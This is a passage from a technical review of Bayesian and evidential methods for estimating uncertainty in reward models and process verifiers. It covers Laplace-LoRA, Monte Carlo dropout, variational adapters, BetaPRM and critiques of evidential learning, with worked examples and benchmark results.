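Computing the numerator for a given $\theta$ takes one pass over the training data. The denominator is an integral over all possible parameter settings, which nobody can compute for a neural network. Even a Gaussian approximation to the posterior is too large to store, because the covariance matrix for seven billion parameters has $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries. The matrix for a single rank-16 LoRA adapter with 131,072 weights would still have 17 billion entries and take up about 69 GB at four bytes each. Practical methods therefore treat only some of the parameters as uncertain and assume a convenient form for their posterior.

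### A Bayesian linear head

The option that needs the least compute is to freeze the language model and treat only the final linear layer as uncertain. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, the score is $\theta^\top z$, where $z$ is an embedding and $\theta$ is the layer's weights, and each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$. The Laplace approximation then replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the most probable weights, which ordinary training with weight decay already finds. The curvature of the loss at that point determines the Gaussian's width. The less the loss rises when a weight changes slightly, the more values of that weight remain plausible, and the wider the Gaussian is in that direction.

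The matrix of curvatures is the Hessian $H$, and its inverse is the covariance of the weights. For the Bradley–Terry loss,

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top, \qquad w_i = p_i(1-p_i), \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z},$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the choice that the person made. A comparison adds information only along the difference between its two embeddings. A predicted tie has weight 0.25, and a choice that the model predicts with 95% confidence has weight 0.05.

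Suppose an embedding has two features, $\lambda = 1$, and the training data hold 396 comparisons, all predicted ties, between answers that differ by one unit in the first feature and agree in the second. The comparisons add $396 \times 0.25 = 99$ to the first diagonal entry, so $H = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$. An answer with $z = (1,0)$ has uncertainty $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$, and one with $z = (0,1)$ has uncertainty $\sqrt{1/1} = 1$. The weight of the second feature is as uncertain as it was before training because the compared answers never differ in that feature.

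Choosing between two answers depends on the uncertainty of their score difference, which is given by the same formula with $z - z'$ in place of $z$. For example, if the answers have features $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$, each score has an uncertainty of about 1. But the answers share the second feature, so their difference is $(1,0)$, and its uncertainty is only 0.1. *RewardUQ* instead computes bounds on a preference from the two separate uncertainties, assuming that one score takes its highest plausible value while the other takes its lowest. In this example, that makes the range for the score difference twenty times too wide.

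Omitting the weights $w_i$ or misscaling the prior changes $u$ considerably. *RewardUQ* leaves out the weights because they change whenever $\theta$ does, and recomputing the sum takes a lot of computation when new comparisons keep arriving. Without them, a predicted tie counts four times too much and a 95% prediction about twenty times too much, so $u$ is too small, especially where the model is confident. The prior needs rescaling because the training loss is usually an average over $n$ comparisons, while $H$ is a sum. A weight-decay strength of $\lambda$ in the loss therefore corresponds to $n\lambda$ in $H$. With 62,000 comparisons, using $\lambda$ in $H$ instead inflates $u$ about 250-fold in directions that the data do not cover.

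A linear head is small enough for the full matrix. The reward head in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) has about 512 parameters, so its covariance has some 262,000 entries. The method adds the Laplace step to a finished reward model and uses the uncertainty to decide which comparisons people should label next. Some implementations keep only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, which is riskier than it looks. Suppose the two features always changed together in training, giving

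$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 50 & 49 \\ 49 & 50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For $z = (1,-1)$, where the features move in opposite directions, the full matrix gives an uncertainty of 1.41 and the diagonal gives 0.2. *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (2025) used a diagonal approximation for the classification head of a question-answering model. When the model could decline the questions it was least confident about, its accuracy on the rest was slightly higher with the Laplace step than without it. The paper calls the effect modest.

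The Laplace step leaves the central score unchanged, but it can pull a predicted preference towards 50%. A two-point lead means an 88% preference if the lead is certain, and about 78% if its standard deviation is also two points. Because the same answer remains ahead, best-of-N returns what it did before unless the system subtracts a penalty for uncertainty.

### Laplace over adapter weights

The Laplace approximation also works for LoRA adapters, whose weights act inside many layers of the network. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied this method, known as Laplace-LoRA, to reward models. They trained the adapter in the usual way and then estimated the covariance $\Sigma$ of its weights from the curvature. The score is no longer a linear function of the uncertain weights, so they linearised it around the trained values:

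$$r_\theta(x,y) \approx r_{\text{MAP}}(x,y) + g^\top(\theta - \theta_{\text{MAP}}),$$

where $r_{\text{MAP}}$ is the ordinary score and $g$ is its gradient with respect to the adapter weights. A linear function of Gaussian weights is itself Gaussian, so the score has the distribution

$$r(x,y) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(r_{\text{MAP}}(x,y),\, \Lambda(x,y)\big), \qquad \Lambda(x,y) = g^\top \Sigma\, g.$$

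For a linear head, $g$ is simply $z$, and $\Lambda$ reduces to the $u^2$ of the previous method.

The covariance needs further shortcuts, and *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes two. The first replaces the exact curvature with the Fisher information, an average of products of gradients under the model's own predictions. The second gives each layer a separate block, written as a Kronecker product of one matrix for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. For a rank-8 adapter matrix with 4,096 inputs, this cuts 1.07 billion entries to 16.8 million, still as many as in the frozen 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the method therefore compresses the factors again and needs a backward pass through the model at test time. Separate blocks also have the same fault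 between layers that the diagonal approximation has between weights, because they miss changes in two layers that cancel each other on the training data but not elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues turned the variance into a more cautious score in two ways:

$$r_{\text{MAP}} - k\sqrt{\Lambda} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r_{\text{MAP}} - k\Lambda.$$

Penalizing the standard deviation can favor a different answer than penalizing the variance. Suppose answer A scores 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and answer B scores 2.6 with a standard deviation of 1.0. With $k = 1$, B wins under the standard-deviation penalty, 1.6 to 1.5, but A wins under the variance penalty, 1.75 to 1.6. The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling all rewards quadruples the variance, and $k$ then has to be halved to keep the same ranking.

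The experiment used a "gold" reward model with seven billion parameters as a substitute for human judgement. The gold model labelled pairs of answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and a 70-million-parameter reward model learned from the labels. The policy then generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Sorting them by the small model's score made it possible to estimate the average result of best-of-N for every $N$ up to 12,500. As $N$ grew, the small model's score for the selected answers necessarily rose. Their gold score rose at first and then fell at large $N$, a decline known as over-optimisation.

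Both penalties improved the gold score considerably at large $N$, though Yang and colleagues plot the gains without giving figures for them. The two penalties performed similarly for $k$ between 1 and 10, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance penalty at smaller $N$. At values of $k$ up to 30, the standard-deviation penalty deteriorated more. An ensemble of ordinary reward models also clearly beat a single one, and adding Laplace-LoRA to each member improved it further. In their conclusion, Yang and colleagues extend the claim to reinforcement learning, but the workshop version contains no such experiment.

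The result supports the penalty more than it supports $\Lambda$ as a measure of error, because the experiment did not test whether $\Lambda$ was larger on answers the small model overrated. The test was also narrow, because the small model learned from answers by the same policy whose answers it later scored. The inputs therefore became unfamiliar only through selection, not through a new subject or policy.

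The formula for combining Laplace-LoRA with an ensemble treats the members as independent and gives their mean score the variance $\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k \Lambda_k$, which ignores disagreement between members. For example, if three members score an answer 1, 2 and 3, each with a variance of 0.3, the formula gives a combined variance of 0.1. The law of total variance adds the variance of the three scores to the members' average variance, which gives $0.3 + 0.67 = 0.97$.

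Later work keeps the penalty but tries other uncertainty estimates in it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of its own uncertainty estimate from the reward in best-of-N. It compares this method with selection by reward alone and by the uncertainty estimate alone on three sets of reasoning problems, GSM8K, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, scores the same answer several times with different values zeroed each time, and uses the spread of the scores to estimate uncertainty. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Bayesian methods for LoRA adapters, uses a dropout rate of 10%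 in the adapter and ten passes per input. *RewardUQ* tests a version that saves compute by applying dropout only just before the final layer, so the layers below need to run only once.

The theoretical case for the method is that training with dropout is a form of approximate Bayesian inference, in which random masks stand in for draws from the posterior. How good the approximation is depends on whether the masks vary the weights as much as the data leave them uncertain. A linear head makes this easy to check. If dropout removes each feature with probability $\rho$ and scales up the rest to compensate, the variance of the score is

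$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\sum_j \theta_j^2 z_j^2.$$

The number of training examples does not appear in this formula. The data affect the variance only through the trained weights, and a large weight produces a large variance even if a million comparisons have determined its value precisely.

In the two-feature example, suppose a different set of comparisons gives the same $H = \mathrm{diag}(100,1)$ but a learned weight of 2 on the first feature, with weight decay leaving the second at 0. At $\rho = 0.1$, dropout gives the well-covered answer $(1,0)$ a standard deviation of 0.67 and the poorly covered answer $(0,1)$ a standard deviation of 0. The Laplace approximation reverses the order, giving 0.1 and 1. Dropout in deeper layers is harder to analyse and may behave better, but its spread still measures how sensitive the score is to missing internal values. That sensitivity may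 not grow on unfamiliar inputs, so a developer has to check whether it does. The developer should also tune the dropout rate on held-out data, because the rate directly scales the spread.

### Variational adapters and in-context posteriors

Variational inference chooses a family of simple distributions and adjusts their parameters during training to approximate the posterior. The objective favors weights that explain the data and penalizes distance between the learned distribution and the prior. Samplawski and colleagues tested several versions for LoRA adapters. BLoB learns a mean and a variance for every weight in one of the adapter's two matrices. ScalaBL learns them only for a short vector between the two matrices, with as many entries as the adapter's rank. Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) skips this training and adds noise to a finished adapter, using the largest amount that keeps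 the loss on a reference set almost unchanged. In the benchmark, the reference set is the training data, so the noise level reflects how much noise the adapter tolerates on examples it was trained on.

In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) put a small random matrix behind each adapter matrix and pass the random matrix through a learned invertible transformation, so the posterior need not be Gaussian. They report that this reduces expected calibration error by up to 84%, using about 1.2 times the resources needed to train an ordinary adapter. They tested the method on models that answer questions and generate text, not on verifiers.

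Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, place the posterior on the preference itself instead of on the weights. Their reward model reads $N$ example preferences together with the new pair, so a user can change what it rewards by changing the examples. For each answer the final layer outputs a utility $v$ and a confidence $s$. With subscripts $w$ and $l$ for the preferred and the rejected answer, the probability that people prefer the first follows a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution on the range from 0 to 1, with mean and concentration

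$$\mu = \sigma(v_w - v_l), \qquad \tau = 1 + \log(1+e^{s_w}) + \log(1+e^{s_l}).$$

The variance is $\mu(1-\mu)/(\tau+1)$, so a larger $\tau$ means less uncertainty. The training loss decreases as the probability of the recorded choice increases, and it includes a penalty, weighted by $\lambda/N$, for moving away from a uniform prior.

The accuracy gains are substantial. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.8% with more examples, and calibration on moral dilemmas was better than that of a language model acting as judge. Both results concern the mean $\mu$. Whether $\tau$ indicates reliability is another matter, and a theorem in the paper gives reason for doubt. For a single recorded choice, Hong and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest at

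$$\tau^* = 2 + \frac{N}{\lambda}, \qquad \mu^* = \frac{1 + N/\lambda}{2 + N/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and 16 examples, the best output is $\tau = 18$ and $\mu = 0.94$. This is the posterior after 16 people have all preferred the first answer, but the data contain only one judgement of this pair, and the 16 examples concern other prompts.

If people disagree about a pair and a share $q$ of them prefers the first answer, the same calculation gives $\mu^* = (1 + qN/\lambda)/(2 + N/\lambda)$ and leaves $\tau^*$ unchanged. The ideal concentration thus depends on the number of examples in the prompt, not on the pair. A real network will miss this ideal by different amounts on different inputs, but nothing in the loss would lower $\tau$ on unfamiliar ones. Hong and colleagues present the theorem as protection against over-optimisation because it keeps $\mu$ below 1. The theorem limits extreme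 confidence on training pairs, but it cannot be used to identify the answers that the model overrates.

### Feature collapse

A Bayesian linear head has the same limit as an ensemble of heads on a frozen network, because its uncertainty depends on the text only through the embedding $z$. Feature collapse occurs when the network maps an unfamiliar input to the embedding of a familiar one, so both get the same uncertainty. In the two-feature example, suppose the network maps both routine algebra solutions and a faulty topology proof written in the same tidy style to $(1,0)$. The proof then gets the same uncertainty as the algebra solutions, 0.1, however few topology proofs the training data contained. Using a full Hessian, a different prior or more posterior samples would still give both the same uncertainty.

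Collapse is a natural result of training because a verifier's loss depends on the labels. The network can discard any difference between inputs that doesn't help predict those labels, including differences that would have shown an input to be new. A developer can check for collapse by collecting the verifier's confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs and finding the nearest training embeddings. If the mistakes lie among familiar examples, no adjustment to the head will reveal them.

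The quality of frozen features matters. In *RewardUQ*, methods that kept the network frozen did worse than those that trained its deeper layers when both started from a general language model. The frozen methods improved greatly when they started from a model already trained as a reward model. This is only indirect evidence about collapse, because the ranking score mixes accuracy with confidence and the test set is a standard benchmark. Further reward training might even make collapse worse while it raises accuracy.

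One way to address this is to model uncertainty in layers before the final one. In Laplace-LoRA, the gradient $g$ depends on the activations in every layer that has an adapter. The algebra solution and the topology proof can therefore have different variances even if their final embeddings are identical, as long as their activations differ in some layer with an adapter. However, the pretrained weights stay fixed, so if the network maps both inputs to the same activations before the first adapter, their variances will be the same.

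The other reply is to train the network to preserve distances. For inputs $x$ and $x'$ at distance $d(x,x')$, the embeddings should satisfy

$$a\, d(x,x') \le \lVert z - z' \rVert \le b\, d(x,x')$$

for positive constants $a$ and $b$. The lower bound prevents distant inputs from sharing an embedding. The difficulty for text lies in choosing $d$. Changing one sign in a proof alters a single character and can make the proof worthless, while a complete paraphrase may leave its quality unchanged. A distance based on wording would preserve the wrong differences, and one based on meaning needs a model that already recognises them. Neither *RewardUQ* nor *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* includes a method of this kind, so its value for verifiers is an open question.

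### What deeper Bayesian methods achieve on unfamiliar inputs

Samplawski and colleagues tested the first reply on models that answer multiple-choice questions. These models resemble outcome verifiers because their probabilities can be compared with right answers. In one experiment they trained adapters on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested them on harder questions in biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics. The table gives expected calibration error (lower is better) for the model with eight billion parameters, and the last column averages the five subjects. Temperature scaling, a simple baseline, divides all of a model's raw scores by one constant fitted on held-out data.

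| Method | OpenBookQA | Five other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.056 | 0.218 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.060 | 0.219 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 0.057 | 0.192 |
| TFB | 0.041 | 0.168 |
| BLoB | 0.033 | 0.149 |
| ScalaBL | 0.026 | 0.141 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.033 | 0.126 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.071 | 0.114 |

Dropout did not reduce the error on the new subjects. The variational methods and Laplace-LoRA reduced it by a third to a half, but so did temperature scaling, which applies the same constant to every input and so cannot distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Any method that lowers confidence everywhere will look better on questions that the model often gets wrong, so most of the improvement does not require detecting unfamiliar inputs.

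Laplace-LoRA's good result is not necessarily evidence of detection. On ARC-Challenge, with only 1,119 training questions and a test set of the same kind, the same model answered 88% of questions correctly with Laplace-LoRA, but its calibration error was 0.429, compared with 0.079 for the ordinary adapter. At that accuracy, most of the error must come from underconfidence. In another test, a smaller model was trained to evaluate logical formulas and tested on the same problems drawn as circuits. Its calibration error was 0.131 with Laplace-LoRA and 0.126 without. Samplawski and colleagues call the method's performance inconsistent and say its memory demands limit its use on larger models.

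A test on medical images was more encouraging. When the researchers added heavy noise to the images, ordinary adapters stayed confident on the ones they misclassified, while Laplace-LoRA and the variational methods became much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

The benefit of a Bayesian adapter also depends on the amount of training data. On Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, the calibration error with 160 training examples was 0.264 for an ordinary adapter and 0.126 for BLoB. With 10,234 examples, the errors were 0.053 and 0.035. Reward models often learn from tens of thousands of comparisons, so a Bayesian adapter may add little on familiar inputs, and its extra computation would have to be justified by better results on unfamiliar ones.

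The benchmark has no last-layer method, so it does not show how much of any gain comes from treating deeper layers as uncertain. A developer can measure this on one verifier by fitting both a Bayesian linear head and Laplace-LoRA, then comparing their uncertainties on the verifier's confident mistakes. If Laplace-LoRA ranks those mistakes no higher in uncertainty than the linear head does, treating the deeper layers as uncertain has not recovered the distinctions that the embedding lost.

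## Predicting a distribution for each reasoning step

Ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate uncertainty in the verifier's parameters. When a PRM is trained on rollouts, the counts behind its labels provide another source of information about uncertainty. A label that records only the fraction of successful rollouts, $K/N$, omits the number of rollouts, so 1 success in 2 and 8 successes in 16 both become 0.5. Two designs from 2026 keep the counts. BetaPRM trains a single network to output a distribution over each prefix's success probability, and BayesianPRM uses the counts to weight the heads of an ensemble.

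### A mean and a concentration for each prefix

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, build BetaPRM by adding one linear output to an ordinary PRM. After each step, the network gives the usual score $\mu$, the probability of "Yes" rather than "No", and a positive number $\kappa$, the concentration. Together they define a Beta distribution over the success probability, with parameters $\mu\kappa$ and $(1-\mu)\kappa$. Its mean is $\mu$ and its standard deviation is

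$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

When the mean is 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.18 at $\kappa = 4$ and 0.04 at $\kappa = 99$, so two prefixes can have the same score and very different uncertainties.

The training loss rewards distributions under which the observed counts are probable. If the success probability follows the predicted Beta distribution, and $K$ follows a binomial distribution for each value of it, then averaging over the possible values gives the Beta-Binomial probability

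$$p(K \mid N, \mu, \kappa) = \binom{N}{K}\frac{B\big(K+\mu\kappa,\; N-K+(1-\mu)\kappa\big)}{B\big(\mu\kappa,\; (1-\mu)\kappa\big)},$$

where $B$ is the Beta function. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.8. A count of 13 in 16 has a probability of 23% at $\kappa = 99$ and 10% at $\kappa = 4$, so the loss favours the narrow distribution. A count of 8 in 16 has a probability of 0.9% at $\kappa = 99$ and 3.4% at $\kappa = 4$, so the loss favours the wide one.

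One count per prefix says little about $\kappa$, but many prefixes with similar predictions say a lot. Their success rates should vary around $\mu$ with variance

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{K}{N}\right) = \mu(1-\mu)\left[\frac{1}{N} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\frac{1}{\kappa+1}\right].$$

The $1/N$ term comes from sampling noise in the rollouts, and the rest comes from differences in the success probability. At $\mu = 0.8$ and $N = 16$, sampling noise alone gives a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard deviation rises to 0.11 at a concentration of $\kappa = 99$ and to 0.20 at $\kappa = 4$. Fitting $\kappa$ by likelihood therefore sets it according to how much the counts vary beyond sampling noise.

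### A penalty that only lowers the concentration

Li and colleagues add a second term to the loss for each step:

$$\lambda_{\text{reg}}\,\Big|\,\mathrm{sg}(\mu) - \frac{K}{N}\Big|\;\kappa, \qquad \lambda_{\text{reg}} = 0.05.$$

The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, makes training treat $\mu$ as a constant in this term, so the term changes only the concentration (and any parameters the concentration output shares with the rest of the network). Without it, the term would also pull $\mu$ towards the noisy fraction $K/N$, which the method is meant to avoid.

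Li and colleagues correctly write that the term discourages a high $\kappa$ when prediction and count disagree, but they are wrong that it encourages one when the two agree. Its gradient with respect to $\kappa$ is $\lambda_{\text{reg}}|\mu - K/N|$, which is never negative, so the term can only lower $\kappa$ or leave it unchanged, and any increase has to come from the likelihood.

It also lowers $\kappa$ when the prediction is perfect, because $K/N$ misses the true probability by chance. For example, if a group of prefixes all have a success probability of exactly 0.5 and the verifier predicts 0.5 for each, $K/N$ from 16 rollouts is still off by 0.098 on average. The likelihood counters this effect, and the expected loss is lowest at a $\kappa$ of about 20, which gives a standard deviation of 0.11 although the true spread is zero. More training prefixes would not change that value, but a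 smaller $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ would, so $\sigma$ depends partly on a setting that the developer chooses.

The penalty seems to help selection. Without it, average best-of-16 accuracy for one of the four verifiers fell from 36.65% to 35.63%, with a drop on every benchmark. Li and colleagues also plot $\kappa$ during training. Its mean and 90th percentile both fall at first and then recover, and the 90th percentile recovers more strongly. So the network gives some prefixes a much higher concentration than others, but the plot cannot show whether those are the right prefixes.

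### Selection and error detection

The experiments use VisualPRM400K-v1.1, a training set of about 565,000 solutions to problems with images. It includes the number of successes in 16 rollouts for each of 3.2 million steps. Li and colleagues trained BetaPRM and a standard PRM from each of four vision-language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the standard PRM with cross-entropy on the same fractions $K/N$. All verifiers chose among the same 16 answers per question, generated by InternVL2.5-8B. A single answer from that model is right 28.7% of the time on average over four benchmarks. The error-detection score is F1 on steps that people marked as correct or wrong.

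| Starting model | Best-of-16, standard PRM | Best-of-16, BetaPRM | Gain in points | Error detection, standard PRM | Error detection, BetaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 36.5% | 37.7% | 1.29 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 35.7% | 37.2% | 1.46 | 60.7 | 61.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 33.3% | 36.7% | 3.37 | 61.5 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.2% | 37.8% | 2.66 | 62.2 | 62.9 |

Error detection hardly changes, but selection improves for all four models. It is hard to say how much of that improvement comes from the concentration. The standard PRM ranks answers by their average step score. BetaPRM ranks them by $\bar\mu - \lambda h$, where $\bar\mu$ is its own average step score and $h$ is the share of steps whose deviation exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Li and colleagues picked $\lambda$ and $\tau$ from a grid of 15 combinations, while the standard PRM had no comparable setting to tune.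 They did not test BetaPRM's $\mu$ without the penalty $\lambda h$, so the gain could come from better means, the penalty or the tuning.

The paper reports no variation over training seeds either. OlympiadBench scores differ by multiples of two thirds of a point, which fits a test of 150 problems, so InternVL2.5-8B's four-point gain there amounts to six problems. Two sets of results use the same verifier, rule and number of answers, yet their accuracies differ by up to 0.7 points. A gain of three points is probably real, but a gain of 1.3 points is less certain.

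### Spending samples where the score is uncertain

Best-of-16 generates 16 answers even when the first four contain a clear winner. Li and colleagues use the deviations to spend fewer. Their procedure, adaptive computation allocation, starts with four complete solutions and computes for each, over its $T$ steps,

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (\mu_t - 0.5\,\sigma_t), \qquad U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sigma_t.$$

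Sampling stops if the best solution's $S - 0.3U$ is higher than every other solution's $S + 0.3U$. Suppose the two best solutions have $S$ of 0.80 and 0.72. If both have $U = 0.10$, sampling stops because 0.77 is higher than 0.75. If both have $U = 0.20$, sampling continues because 0.74 is lower than 0.78.

The procedure then takes the runner-up with the highest $S + 0.3U$ and finds the earliest step where $\mu_t - \sigma_t$ is below 0.3. If no step qualifies, it uses the step with the largest $\sigma_t$. It keeps the solution up to that point, discards the rest and samples four new continuations. This repeats until the stopping rule is met or the total reaches 16.

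The bounds are not confidence intervals, because the factor 0.3 is a tuned constant and the average of the step deviations is not the deviation of the average score. The rule also compares solutions rather than answers, so the procedure can keep sampling unnecessarily when two strong solutions have the same final answer.

The procedure used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than generating all 16 answers and was more accurate in all eight combinations of two verifiers and four benchmarks. The gain in accuracy came from stopping early. When Li and colleagues removed the stopping rule but still repaired uncertain solutions, accuracy was lower than with ordinary best-of-16 in six combinations and equal in two. They suggest that extra candidates can make an imperfect verifier more likely to choose a wrong answer, which is over-optimisation on a small scale.

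To test whether the procedure needs a learned concentration, Li and colleagues also ran it on a standard PRM, once with no uncertainty and once with the proxy $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which depends only on the score. The table gives the average accuracy over the four benchmarks and the total number of tokens.

| Verifier and uncertainty | Accuracy, InternVL2.5-8B | Tokens (millions) | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Tokens (millions) |
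|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaPRM, learned | 37.6% | 15.8 | 38.8% | 16.0 |
| Standard PRM, proxy | 35.5% | 19.1 | 36.9% | 17.7 |
| Standard PRM, none | 34.5% | 13.8 | 35.2% | 11.9 |

BetaPRM scores about two points higher than the proxy and uses fewer tokens, but the two methods differ in their verifiers as well as their uncertainty estimates. With a fixed budget of 16 answers, BetaPRM was already 3.4 and 2.7 points ahead of the standard PRM for these two models, and adaptive allocation did not widen the gap.

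The difference in tokens may also have a simpler cause. The proxy equals the Beta deviation at $\kappa = 0$, so it is always larger than BetaPRM's deviation, yet all versions use the same constants. As a result, any step scoring below 0.74 counts as a place to cut with the proxy, compared with only those below 0.41 at $\kappa = 20$. The proxy's wider bounds also delay stopping. A fairer control would keep BetaPRM's means, give every prefix the same $\kappa$, and retune the constants. If that control did as well, it would show that varying $\kappa$ between prefixes doesn't help.

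### The critique of learned second-order distributions

BetaPRM belongs to a family of methods, often called evidential deep learning, that train a network, by minimising a loss, to output a distribution over probabilities. Several theoretical papers argue that such training cannot produce faithful estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, start with repeated tosses of one coin. Many methods predict a distribution over the probability of an outcome and score it by the average loss of probabilities drawn from it. The usual losses are convex, so this average is at least as high as the loss at the distribution's mean. A prediction that puts all its weight on one probability therefore scores best. After either 7 heads in 10 tosses or 700 in 1,000, the average loss is lowest when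 the prediction is completely certain that the probability of heads is 0.7.

The common remedy is to penalize predictions for moving away from a uniform distribution, but the strength of the penalty then determines how uncertain the best prediction is. In a simulation with 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, Bengs and colleagues measured the entropy of the best prediction on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (a uniform distribution). It was 0 with a penalty strength of 0.00001, 4.9 with 0.1 and 8.2 with 10. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) extend the argument from particular losses to losses in general and conclude that no loss seems to reward a faithful report of epistemic uncertainty in the way that log-loss rewards a faithful probability.

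Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose a standard for judging whether a second-order prediction is faithful. They train an ordinary model many times, each time on a fresh data set of the same size, and use the spread of its predictions for one input as the reference distribution that the second-order prediction should match. In a simulation with 100 fresh data sets, the learned distributions deviated substantially from the reference, especially in the region without training data. Changing the penalty strength over several orders of magnitude did not fix this.

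Jürgens and colleagues also consider losses that average over the predicted distribution and then score the result, as the Beta-Binomial loss does. With a single outcome per input ($N = 1$), the Beta-Binomial probability of a success is $\mu$. The concentration $\kappa$ cancels, so a network could output a concentration of 1 or 1,000 at the same loss.

With $N = 16$, $\kappa$ no longer cancels, so this part of the critique does not apply to BetaPRM. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, explain that repeated labels can show how the true probabilities vary among inputs that receive the same prediction. Suppose a model gives every X-ray in a group a 50% chance of showing a fracture that needs a cast. All the scans may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not. One label per scan gives a fifty-fifty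 split in both cases. With two independent opinions per scan, doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones. In general, $k$ labels per input are enough to estimate the first $k$ moments of the true probabilities within the group. A mean and a variance therefore require only two labels per input, far fewer than BetaPRM's sixteen rollouts.

### What the concentration measures

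The counts can be used to estimate how much the true success probability varies among prefixes for which the network gives the same output. Ahdritz and colleagues call this variation epistemic because a better model could tell the prefixes apart, but more data of the same kind would not reduce it.

Suppose the network cannot tell apart two equally common kinds of prefix, one with a success probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.3. The best mean is 0.6, and a Beta distribution with the same spread has a standard deviation of 0.3 and a concentration of about 1.7. Training on a million more of these prefixes would give the same values, not a narrower distribution. Twenty verifiers trained on separate samples of that size would all give about 0.6, so the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues would be nearly a point, and an ensemble would show almost no disagreement. The concentration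 is still useful here, because the standard deviation it implies, 0.3, is exactly how far the score is from the truth for every one of these prefixes, an error the ensemble would not detect.

In the opposite case, the prefix is unfamiliar and few training examples constrain the concentration $\kappa$. If the training data contain three topology proofs, each with 8 successes in 16 rollouts, the counts vary less than sampling noise alone would predict. The likelihood then favours a very high $\kappa$, as it would for three million such proofs. A concentration of 50 therefore does not measure how many similar examples the network has seen, although it may look like evidence from 50 rollouts. For a subject absent from training, no counts constrain $\kappa$, so its value depends on how the network extrapolates.

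Jürgens and colleagues make a related point about count data modelled with a Poisson distribution whose rate varies. The loss then has a single best solution, the distribution that best describes the counts, but this distribution need not resemble the spread from retraining. The same holds for the Beta-Binomial.

If a flexible network can memorise a training prefix, the loss is lowest at $\mu = K/N$ with $\kappa$ growing without limit, because no wider distribution makes that count more probable. Training for a single epoch, as Li and colleagues did, limits memorisation, and so does the penalty. But the penalty also leaves a deviation that more data does not remove, like the 0.11 in the earlier example. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) describe this as a general fault of evidential methods, whose epistemic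 uncertainty does not vanish even with infinite data. They argue that these methods are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and that they can help with practical tasks despite measuring uncertainty poorly.

BetaPRM's gains in selection are therefore weak evidence about $\kappa$, and Li and colleagues do not directly test whether a low concentration predicts a large error. They could do so with held-out counts like those they already had. Among prefixes with a score of 0.8, success rates should have a standard deviation of about 0.20 where the network predicts $\kappa = 4$ and 0.11 where it predicts $\kappa = 99$. If the standard deviation is the same in both groups, the concentration carries no information. Passing this test on familiar problems would not show that $\kappa$ is reliable on unfamiliar ones. It also would not show that $\kappa$ is reliable for a different policy,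 because $\kappa$ describes the rollouts of the policy that made the labels.

### Weighting the heads of an ensemble by counts

BayesianPRM, the step verifier of Qiao and colleagues, starts from an ensemble of 20 heads kept apart by random priors. Instead of averaging them equally, it gives each head a weight that depends on the prefix. The weights would be easy to compute if rollouts were available. A head that predicts $r_m$ assigns a probability to seeing $K$ successes in $N$, and Bayes' rule multiplies its starting weight by that probability. With equal starting weights,

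$$w_m \propto \Big[r_m^{K}(1-r_m)^{N-K}\Big]^{1/\beta_1}.$$

The temperature $\beta_1$ sets the strength of the update, and $\beta_1 = 1$ is the ordinary rule. A further step moves weight towards lower scores, with its own temperature $\beta_2$:

$$w'_m \propto w_m\, e^{-r_m/\beta_2}, \qquad \tilde r = \sum_m w'_m r_m.$$

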